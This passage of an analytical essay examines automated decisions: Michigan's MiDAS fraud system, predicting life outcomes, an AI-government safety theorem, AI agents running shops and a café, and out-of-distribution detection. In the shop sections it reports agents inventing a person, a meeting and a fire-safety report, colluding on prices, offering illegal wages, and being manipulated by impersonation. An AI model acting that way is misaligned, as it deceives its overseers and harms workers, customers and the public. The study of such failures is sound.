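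Human involvement may explain some of the gap between 85 and 44 per cent, but the cases that went to investigators may also have differed from the rest. The investigators also did not work independently of the software's method. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, with about half of a batch of 28,000 cases reviewed, the state had reversed 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The state reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence.

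The agency could not have learned its error rate from appeals, because only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total, were settled that way. Many people in the other 93 per cent did not know about the finding or had missed the deadline, so an official who assumed they had accepted it would have wrongly thought MiDAS was very accurate.

### The courts

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. In an earlier federal case, the state agreed to suspend collections under the automated system, and Michigan banned by law fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. The law puts a person back in the process, though the Cahoo complaint alleged that after August 2015 staff decided cases with no more discretion than under the automated system.

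Compensation took much longer. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state had argued that they already had other remedies. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a court gave it final approval in January 2024, as Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records. Carr puts the number of people covered at about 3,000, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. The group was this small because it could include only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, as Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains.

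The Cahoo lawsuit, against individual officials and contractors, was less successful. A federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in 2023. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and in their remaining claims the state had offered some protections before removing benefits. Chief Judge Sutton wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023) that the plaintiffs had not shown that these procedures broke any clearly established law.

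Michigan introduced a new unemployment system on 9 November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state still wants to automate standard procedures so that staff have more time for complex claims.

### Predicting how a life will go

MiDAS applied fixed rules to events that had already happened. The agency could have asked Bauserman's employer whether he had earned wages in a particular week. Many other systems make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will return to court or a borrower will repay a loan. No record of the outcome exists when those decisions are made.

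*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how well anyone can make such predictions. The data came from a study of more than 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. Researchers in 160 teams used these to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken job training.

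The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half the families and tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. They scored each model by

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means that it is about 2.5 per cent smaller. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that the entries ranged from conventional statistics to machine learning and that all of them predicted poorly. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners.

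The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, including Salganik, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026). They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

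Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The models scored 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. However, complex models added little even for these. Cantrell and colleagues compared each complex model with one that used a single variable, and the median gain was 0.01, or 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gain for height was 0.29 over a model that used only the child's sex, but the simple model matched the complex one once the researchers added the child's height at age nine.

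Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and have so far analysed only half the families, keeping the rest for a final check. They left open whether newer methods, such as TabPFN, a model pretrained on many tables of data, would do better. Larger datasets may also help, although the benefit shrinks as they grow. But no method can use information that the data do not contain. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the Challenge's results partly to events that no model had data on, because they happened in the six years between the last data and the outcome, and partly to outcomes that are rare or noisily measured. If a factory closes when a child is 12, the child's records up to age nine may give no sign of it.

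A prediction with a low score can still be useful. Suppose 6 per cent of households face eviction, and a model picks out a tenth of them, whose risk is 24 per cent, while the rest have a risk of 4 per cent. The model's *R*² is only about 0.06, yet the households it picks out are six times as likely to face eviction as the others. A city could sensibly offer them help with rent. But it would be unfair for a landlord to reject them all, because 76 per cent of them would not have been evicted. Whether a prediction is good enough therefore depends on the decision and on what happens to the people it is wrong about.

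### The case against deciding by prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan defined predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. This definition excludes MiDAS's income formula but includes tools that score defendants, job applicants or families reported for child abuse. The researchers argued that governments and companies should not assume that such tools are legitimate. They examined eight applications of predictive optimization and raised seven objections, which they found applied to all eight.

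Some problems arise in going from a prediction to a decision. Even a correct prediction that a defendant will miss a court date doesn't show whether jail, a text reminder or a bus ticket would be the best response. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the general point that prediction alone can be a poor guide to the effects of hypothetical actions. A model may also be trained to predict the wrong thing. Developers who want to predict crime usually have data on arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law.

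Other objections concern accuracy. The people a system judges may differ from those in its training data, and they may change their behaviour once they know what it rewards. Even without these problems, social outcomes are hard to predict, as the Fragile Families results suggest. A model can also be less accurate for some groups than for others, and adjusting the algorithm may not remove the causes of that difference.

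The remaining objection is that people need a way to contest decisions, but providing one removes much of the saving that justified automation. MiDAS is a good example, although it was not a predictive system. Answering the phone, explaining each accusation and hearing every appeal would have required many more staff.

Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. They did not base this conclusion on the number of possible outcomes. Several of their objections would apply even if someone had listed every consequence of a decision, because a list does not make a prediction accurate or give anyone a chance to be heard.

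### When a statistical rule does better than a person

Defenders of predictive systems reply that somebody has to make these decisions, and that human judgement is often worse. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with statistical rules on questions about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The two did about equally well in many studies, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority.

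Bail is perhaps the best evidence, because judges are supposed to base the decision largely on a prediction. New York law told them to consider whether a defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They found that judges made large errors both in releasing defendants and in detaining them. Judges released nearly half of the defendants that the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

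In a simulation, following the algorithm's ranking would have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or could have reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in failures to appear. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges might have jailed them for good reasons that the records didn't show. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore started with the people whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. The algorithm still did better, and this test did not require them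 to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

The study is strong evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court let software decide alone, because it was a simulation using past cases. Judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a parent with young children out of jail.

A person in jail may lose a job, a home or custody of a child, and nobody can list everything that might follow, whether a judge or software makes the decision. If that ruled out trusting software with the decision, it would seem to rule out trusting judges too. Anyone who would limit AI, but not people, to decisions whose possible outcomes can all be listed must therefore explain why people deal better with unlisted outcomes.

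People can sometimes consider circumstances that a form has no box for. A judge can listen to an unusual explanation, and Bauserman got his money back after someone reviewed what he had submitted. But the Michigan investigators also relied on averaged wages, so putting a person in charge helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to depart from the usual procedure.

Software also repeats its mistakes in every similar case, whereas different judges make different ones. This made MiDAS's averaging formula harmful on a large scale, but it also meant that reviewers could trace thousands of cases to one fault. Thousands of errors that judges had made for different reasons would be much harder to correct.

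### What an AI government would have to know

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) asked when someone could prove in advance that an AI's decisions would be good for a society. In their model, the AI has a finite set of possible actions, such as tax rates, but the society can be in infinitely many states. Each person assigns every state a level of welfare between fixed limits. A formula combines these levels into a single figure for the society, and the AI should maximise the expected total of this figure over time, with later periods counting for less.

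The AI cannot try out policies on a real society, so it needs a world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. Let *p* be the true probabilities and *m* the model's. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measured the difference between them by

*D* = Σ *p*(*s*) × log(*p*(*s*) / *m*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*. They proved that a computable policy can come within ε of the best possible total welfare if, for every state and every action,

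*D* < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / 8*R*².

Here *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest possible totals, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight given to each period relative to the one before.

This condition is very demanding. Suppose each year counts for 95 per cent as much as the last, and people will accept a total that falls short of the best by a tenth of *R*. Then *D* must be below about 8 billionths. If an action really has a 50 per cent chance of causing a recession, the model's estimate can be off by only about 0.006 percentage points. The model must be this accurate for every action in every state of society. By comparison, the models in the Fragile Families Challenge barely improved on guessing the average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might be good enough, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

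The condition also requires the model to allow for every possible state, although, as in Dalrymple's plan, nobody has to list them. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, *D* is infinite and the guarantee fails, however accurate the rest of the model is. A model whose states recorded only how much fraud money Michigan recovered could not represent an eviction.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer thought it unlikely that anyone could use such a policy as a primary tool for social decisions, so they proposed a weaker guarantee, similar to the shield on the water tank. Another AI system, whose workings nobody needs to understand, suggests actions, and a filter blocks any that might lead to a "destructive" state, from which no later policy could bring expected welfare back above a chosen level. A less accurate world model requires a larger safety margin. With a poor model, the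 filter blocks every action and the AI does nothing.

The filter still depends on knowing how inaccurate the model might be, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledged that nobody can measure this exactly without knowing the true probabilities. They also assumed that people's preferences stay fixed and that people can judge the state of a whole society.

Even a correct guarantee would protect society as a whole, not each person in it. If welfare is a simple average, and false accusations of fraud take 34,000 of Michigan's roughly ten million residents from the top of the scale to the bottom, the average would fall by only about a third of one per cent of the scale. The theorem also covers formulas that give more weight to people who are badly off. It excludes the formula that measures a society's welfare solely by its worst-off member, because the AI learns about welfare by asking a sample of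 people and could easily miss that person. A state that used such a filter would still need to protect individuals separately, for example by giving them a hearing before it takes their money.

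## An AI agent running a shop

An AI agent that runs a shop has no fixed list of actions, unlike Michigan's fraud software, which could do only two things with a claim. The agent decides what to sell and at what price, looks for suppliers, and can write anything to its customers, who may ask for anything and may try to trick it. The shop's bank balance is a simple measure of success, but as with the email system, a program could check the balance and miss most of what matters.

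In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, opened a shop run by an AI agent in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid.

### Snacks and tungsten cubes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. (Anthropic left the starting balance out of the instructions it published.)

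Claudius could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Its email tool for contacting wholesalers could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff secretly played the wholesaler. They also restocked the shelves.

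The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Its biggest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes that it priced below what it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. When one of them questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It did refuse to supply sensitive items or give instructions for making harmful substances.

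For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. Anyone listing what could go wrong in a shop would be less likely to think of this than of bad prices.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as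 an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended.

### What Anthropic changed

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, Claudius also received software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, but Anthropic gave it no means of paying them, so that a person would check every purchase.

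One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Weeks with losses became rare. The Decoder describes a chart with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and mostly gains afterwards. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so the chart does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

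Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

These changes improved ordinary trading, but both agents remained easy to mislead and ignorant of the law. An engineer proposed a contract that would set the price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 forbids such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried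 to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius that a man named Mihir had been elected to the job.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the reporters also persuaded it to give away its entire stock, and that it went bankrupt. Like KataGo, the agent did much better with ordinary customers than against people looking for its weaknesses.

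### Larger businesses in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the goods and the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna handles pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

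By September, $60,000 remained, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. A reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna misheard the reporter's order for an Olipop soda and replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, including orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input. The reporter wrote that people still had to approve every decision, and one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store". An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, because Claudius recorded a meeting that never happened.

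As far as Andon Labs knows, Luna became the first AI boss to fire a human employee in August, when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and recommended dismissal only after people prompted it. People then carried out the dismissal.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, with a $21,000 budget and an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent also hired staff. It advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

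Mona was worse at running the café day to day. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered the bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. A member of Andon Labs' staff suspected that it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context window. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested that staff cook them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Some of the spending was on setting up, so a few weeks' figures do not show whether the café could eventually cover its costs.

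Newer models have done better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models, though, fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a strong human strategy could earn.

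In a later version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same street and competed for customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Because the models were competing, this figure is not directly comparable with the human estimate. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the results may understate what agents can do now.

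### What a budget limits

Anthropic let an AI agent, Claudius, sell snacks from a refrigerator. Nobody could have listed everything the agent might do, but the losses were small and its owners could easily afford them. A rule against ever delegating in an open domain would have forbidden even this, so the case is good evidence that listing every possible outcome is not strictly necessary before trusting an AI with a decision.

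A budget can limit losses even when nobody has listed the possible outcomes. If an agent can pay only from an account that holds *B* dollars and cannot be overdrawn, it cannot spend more than *B* plus whatever the shop takes in, whether it buys crisps or a PlayStation. The shop's owner could know roughly the most the agent could spend on the live fish without foreseeing that purchase. In this respect, the limit works like the braking inequality. The limit must apply to total spending because small purchases add up.

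However, a complete list covers every kind of outcome that matters, while a budget covers only one kind of loss. The company that let an agent rebook flights could treat $200 as its worst case because of the assumption that only three results mattered. A shop's total loss is closer to

*L* = *S* + *C* + *H*,

where *S* is the money the agent spends, *C* is what the company comes to owe through promises, fines and lawsuits, and *H* is the harm to everyone else. The budget limits *S*. It limits *L* only if something else limits *C* and *H*.

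The office shop is also a weaker test of delegation than it appears. Claudius could set prices and message customers without approval, but its emails in the first phase never reached a real wholesaler, and a person had to approve its purchases in the second. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users, describes several cases where human checks prevented harm. In one, a customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend on language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing them, which a human reviewer stopped. In another, customers copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and got the agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to make the final purchase. The small losses are therefore stronger evidence for combining a budget with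 human checks than for using a budget alone.

### Promises and contracts

An agent can promise far more than it has. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" in which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to give $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had soon agreed to supply goods costing about $493,345 in return for $40. The cost of those goods was nearly 500 times the roughly $1,001 in its account, and the agent had not yet spent anything to keep its promises.

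After someone asked whether the shop could afford the sale, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Cancelling was easy because the customers were mostly people at technology companies testing the agent for fun. A paying stranger might insist on the deal. A court might refuse to enforce a sale as absurd as that of the Cybertruck, but an unwise discount on an ordinary order would be harder to get out of.

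The company could deduct the cost of each promise from the budget when the agent makes it, just as the cost of each order was deducted from the purchasing agents' shared budget before the order went through. Software could do this easily for store credit, which has a stated value. Promises made in ordinary conversation would be much harder to handle, because the software would have to recognise that a friendly message had committed the company to something and estimate what that might cost.

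The onion contract shows how hard the second step can be. Its $260 looks like a limit on the company's loss, but under the draft terms the company would have paid the customer the difference if onions cost more than $0.65 a pound in January. At a price of *p* dollars a pound, it would have owed

400 × (*p* − 0.65).

That is $940 if onions reach $3, and it has no upper limit. The customer could never have owed the company more than $260, because the price cannot fall below zero. Even a correct charge for this risk would not have made the contract legal.

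### Costs that fall on other people

A spending limit can even give an agent a reason to break the law, because underpaying staff makes the budget last longer. Claudius's offer of $10 an hour was illegal because it was too low. Dismissing a worker also saves money, whether or not the dismissal is fair. Andon Labs protects the people in its San Francisco shop from some of this by being their legal employer instead of Luna.

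In the vending machine simulation, the three models began coordinating prices by email after they learned that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. If real companies' agents agreed on a minimum price, customers would pay more and the companies could face prosecution, but the agents' balances would rise. An owner who watched only the balance would think the agent was doing well.

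Some harms do not affect the balance. When an Andon Labs employee asked for a vending machine's latest safety inspection report, an agent running on the model gpt-oss-20b invented one, with a date and a finding that there were no fire hazards. The employee was testing the agent, but someone who relied on such a report might leave a real hazard in place, and the possible damage from a fire is unrelated to the price of snacks.

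In Stockholm, Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit using a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarises Willison's objection that the experiment burdened outsiders. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, makes broader allegations about Luna, including that it monitored employees and lied about what it had done in the store.

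The wasted police time was a minor harm, but it is still a reason not to call the delegation safe. Anthropic's employees knew that an AI ran their shop, and many enjoyed provoking it, but the police officers in Stockholm had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Andon Labs' budget did not protect them.

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent with access to email, phone and banking that is meant to run any company. A business owner could easily give Pion a spending limit, but reproducing the office shop's other protections would take more work. In that shop, people reviewed purchases, knew enough law to stop a bad contract, and could cancel a foolish promise without upsetting a customer.

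## Whether a system can know that its list is incomplete

People kept the office shop out of trouble partly by noticing things its agent had not considered, such as a law about onions. An agent would need less of this supervision if it could notice them itself. But a system that chooses from a fixed list may have no way to indicate that the right answer is missing.

Suppose a classifier examines photographs of skin and decides between acne and eczema. It calculates a score for each, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of acne is

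*e*^*z*₁ / (*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂),

and eczema gets the rest. The two always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a third condition. If someone uploads a photograph of a skin cancer, the classifier might put acne at 90 per cent simply because the spot looks even less like eczema. An even split wouldn't mean "neither", because the classifier would give the same answer for a rash that could easily be acne or eczema.

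Further evidence doesn't help if the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If cancer starts with a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the photographs show.

A designer can add "something else" to the list with a small probability, but must then guess how it would behave. Suppose a system gives a spot an 80 per cent chance of being acne, 15 of being eczema and 5 of being something else, and the spot then bleeds. Doctors may know that this happens in 1 per cent of acne cases and 2 per cent of eczema cases, but nobody can say how often "something else" bleeds without knowing what it is. If the designer guesses 50 per cent, the probability of something else rises to 69 per cent. If the designer guesses 1 per cent,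 it falls to about 4. The designer would also have to guess how much harm "something else" might do, since the decision to call a doctor depends on that too.

### Reasoning about what nobody has thought of

Economists and philosophers call this problem unawareness. Savage's cook was uncertain whether the sixth egg was rotten but aware that it might be. Someone who had never heard of rotten eggs would be unaware of the possibility and could not give it a probability.

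The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism" (2013) for revising probabilities after discovering a new possibility. People should give the new possibility some probability while keeping the relative probabilities of the old ones the same. If a doctor put acne at 80 per cent and eczema at 20, and now gives cancer 10 per cent, acne should fall to 72 and eczema to 18, so that acne is still four times as likely as eczema. The rule doesn't determine how much probability cancer should get.

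The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the rule does not always hold. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. You should now consider friendship more likely, relative to an affair, than you did before, although both were on your original list. An incomplete list can therefore distort the probabilities assigned to the outcomes on it.

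These rules apply only after somebody has thought of the new possibility. In *Inductive Reasoning about Unawareness* (2013), Simon Grant and John Quiggin asked what people can know beforehand. They showed that in standard logical models of belief and awareness, a person cannot believe that there is something they are unaware of. People can still infer this from experience, by remembering earlier surprises and seeing that others overlook things. Karni and Vierø (2017) later let a decision-maker assign both a probability and a value to discovering a consequence they cannot yet describe.

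Statisticians can sometimes quantify this kind of inference. Suppose a shop's agent has handled 1,000 requests, and 30 of them were each the only one of their kind. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing gives a chance of about 3 per cent (30 in 1,000) that the next request will be of a new kind. The estimate is reliable only if future requests come from the same source as past ones, which would stop being true if reporters set out to break the shop. It also doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of request could do. To act on the estimate, the agent would have to recognise the new request when it arrived.

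### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call an input out of distribution if it is unlike the examples a system learned from. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a detector can learn to recognise such inputs from familiar examples alone. Their detector sorts inputs into known categories and puts everything else into one extra category, much like a "something else" entry on a list.

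They counted the task as learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some training method brings the detector's average error towards the lowest that detectors of its type can achieve. The same method must do this at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

If any combination is possible, the task is not learnable, except in the trivial case where detection involves no real choice. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either source. For instance, a fraudulent invoice may be identical to a genuine one.

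Fang and colleagues then assumed that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. They proved that the task is still not learnable under the following conditions:

- for every input, at least one detector of the chosen type would call it unfamiliar;
- there is no limit on how many different inputs such a detector can accept as familiar;
- the type has a finite "VC dimension", meaning that there is a largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide up in every possible way.

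Common neural networks generally meet the last condition, which in ordinary machine learning normally guarantees that a system can learn from examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result by showing that the task can remain impossible even if the number of examples needed may differ from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. Their proof uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose every unfamiliar input equals that number. However many familiar numbers the learner sees, infinitely many others could be the exception. If the learner accepts every number it hasn't seen, it misses all the unfamiliar inputs, but if it rejects them all, it may reject nearly everything familiar as well.

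The example disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had conjectured that the task is learnable whenever some detector of the chosen type makes no mistakes and the type is easy to learn in the ordinary way. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no training method can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α). If a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent error of a detector that accepts everything.

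### When detection is possible

Fang and colleagues proved that, with no overlap, a large enough standard neural network can learn the task if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This gives closed lists only limited support, because a finite set of inputs can still be far too large to go through, as with the positions in Go. A digital photograph of a million pixels, each with 24 bits of colour, has 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With a single known category, the detectors must also be capable of dividing the possible inputs in almost every conceivable way.

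A known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more useful. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies further than τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of an example it has seen and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as it sees more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that this works, and that a fixed number of examples is enough if all the familiar inputs lie within a known distance of each other. That number may be enormous. If each input consists of ten measurements, and the detector needs an example for every combination of tenths of their ranges, it needs ten billion examples.

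Detection can also succeed without a gap if someone knows a limit on how abruptly the probability of familiar inputs, or of unfamiliar ones, can change from one input to the next. The limit prevents unfamiliar inputs from being concentrated in a tiny space beside familiar ones, as they are in the example with one excluded number.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the earlier work by Fang, Li and colleagues. They found similar limits when they scored detectors on how well they rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, and concluded that one detection method should not be expected to work everywhere. In their view, detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, but it may not be for closer cases.

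Despite these theorems, existing detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. Garov and Chaudhuri suggested that the test data may have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It is hard to establish that the same properties hold where the system will work, because an operator can't tell from familiar examples alone how far away the unfamiliar inputs will be.

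### A robot that asks when it is unsure

A system can also ask for help whenever its confidence is too low, without deciding whether an input is unfamiliar. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner, KnowNo, that does this using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

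In one KnowNo example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a confidence between 0 and 1.

KnowNo sets its confidence threshold using practice scenarios in which people have labelled the correct option. It scores each scenario as 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. Suppose there are 99 practice scenarios and the owner will accept failure in 10 per cent of tasks. KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and calls the 90th *q*. In a new scenario, it keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*. The robot acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

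For example, if *q* is 0.8, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.2 to remain. If the plastic bowl has 0.5 and the metal one has 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl has 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot goes ahead.

If ε is the accepted failure rate, this rule guarantees that

P(the correct option is kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th practice score. When it is no higher, KnowNo keeps the correct option, and the robot succeeds as long as the person chooses correctly when asked.

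The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a model with poor judgement makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 practice scenarios and extended the method to tasks with several steps by ranking each sequence according to the correct step in which the model had the least confidence. In their experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared it with.

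Option E works as a catch-all because the practice scenarios can include cases where it was the right answer. Those cases show how much confidence the model assigns to "not listed" when the correct step is missing. The skin classifier's designer had no such evidence about "something else".

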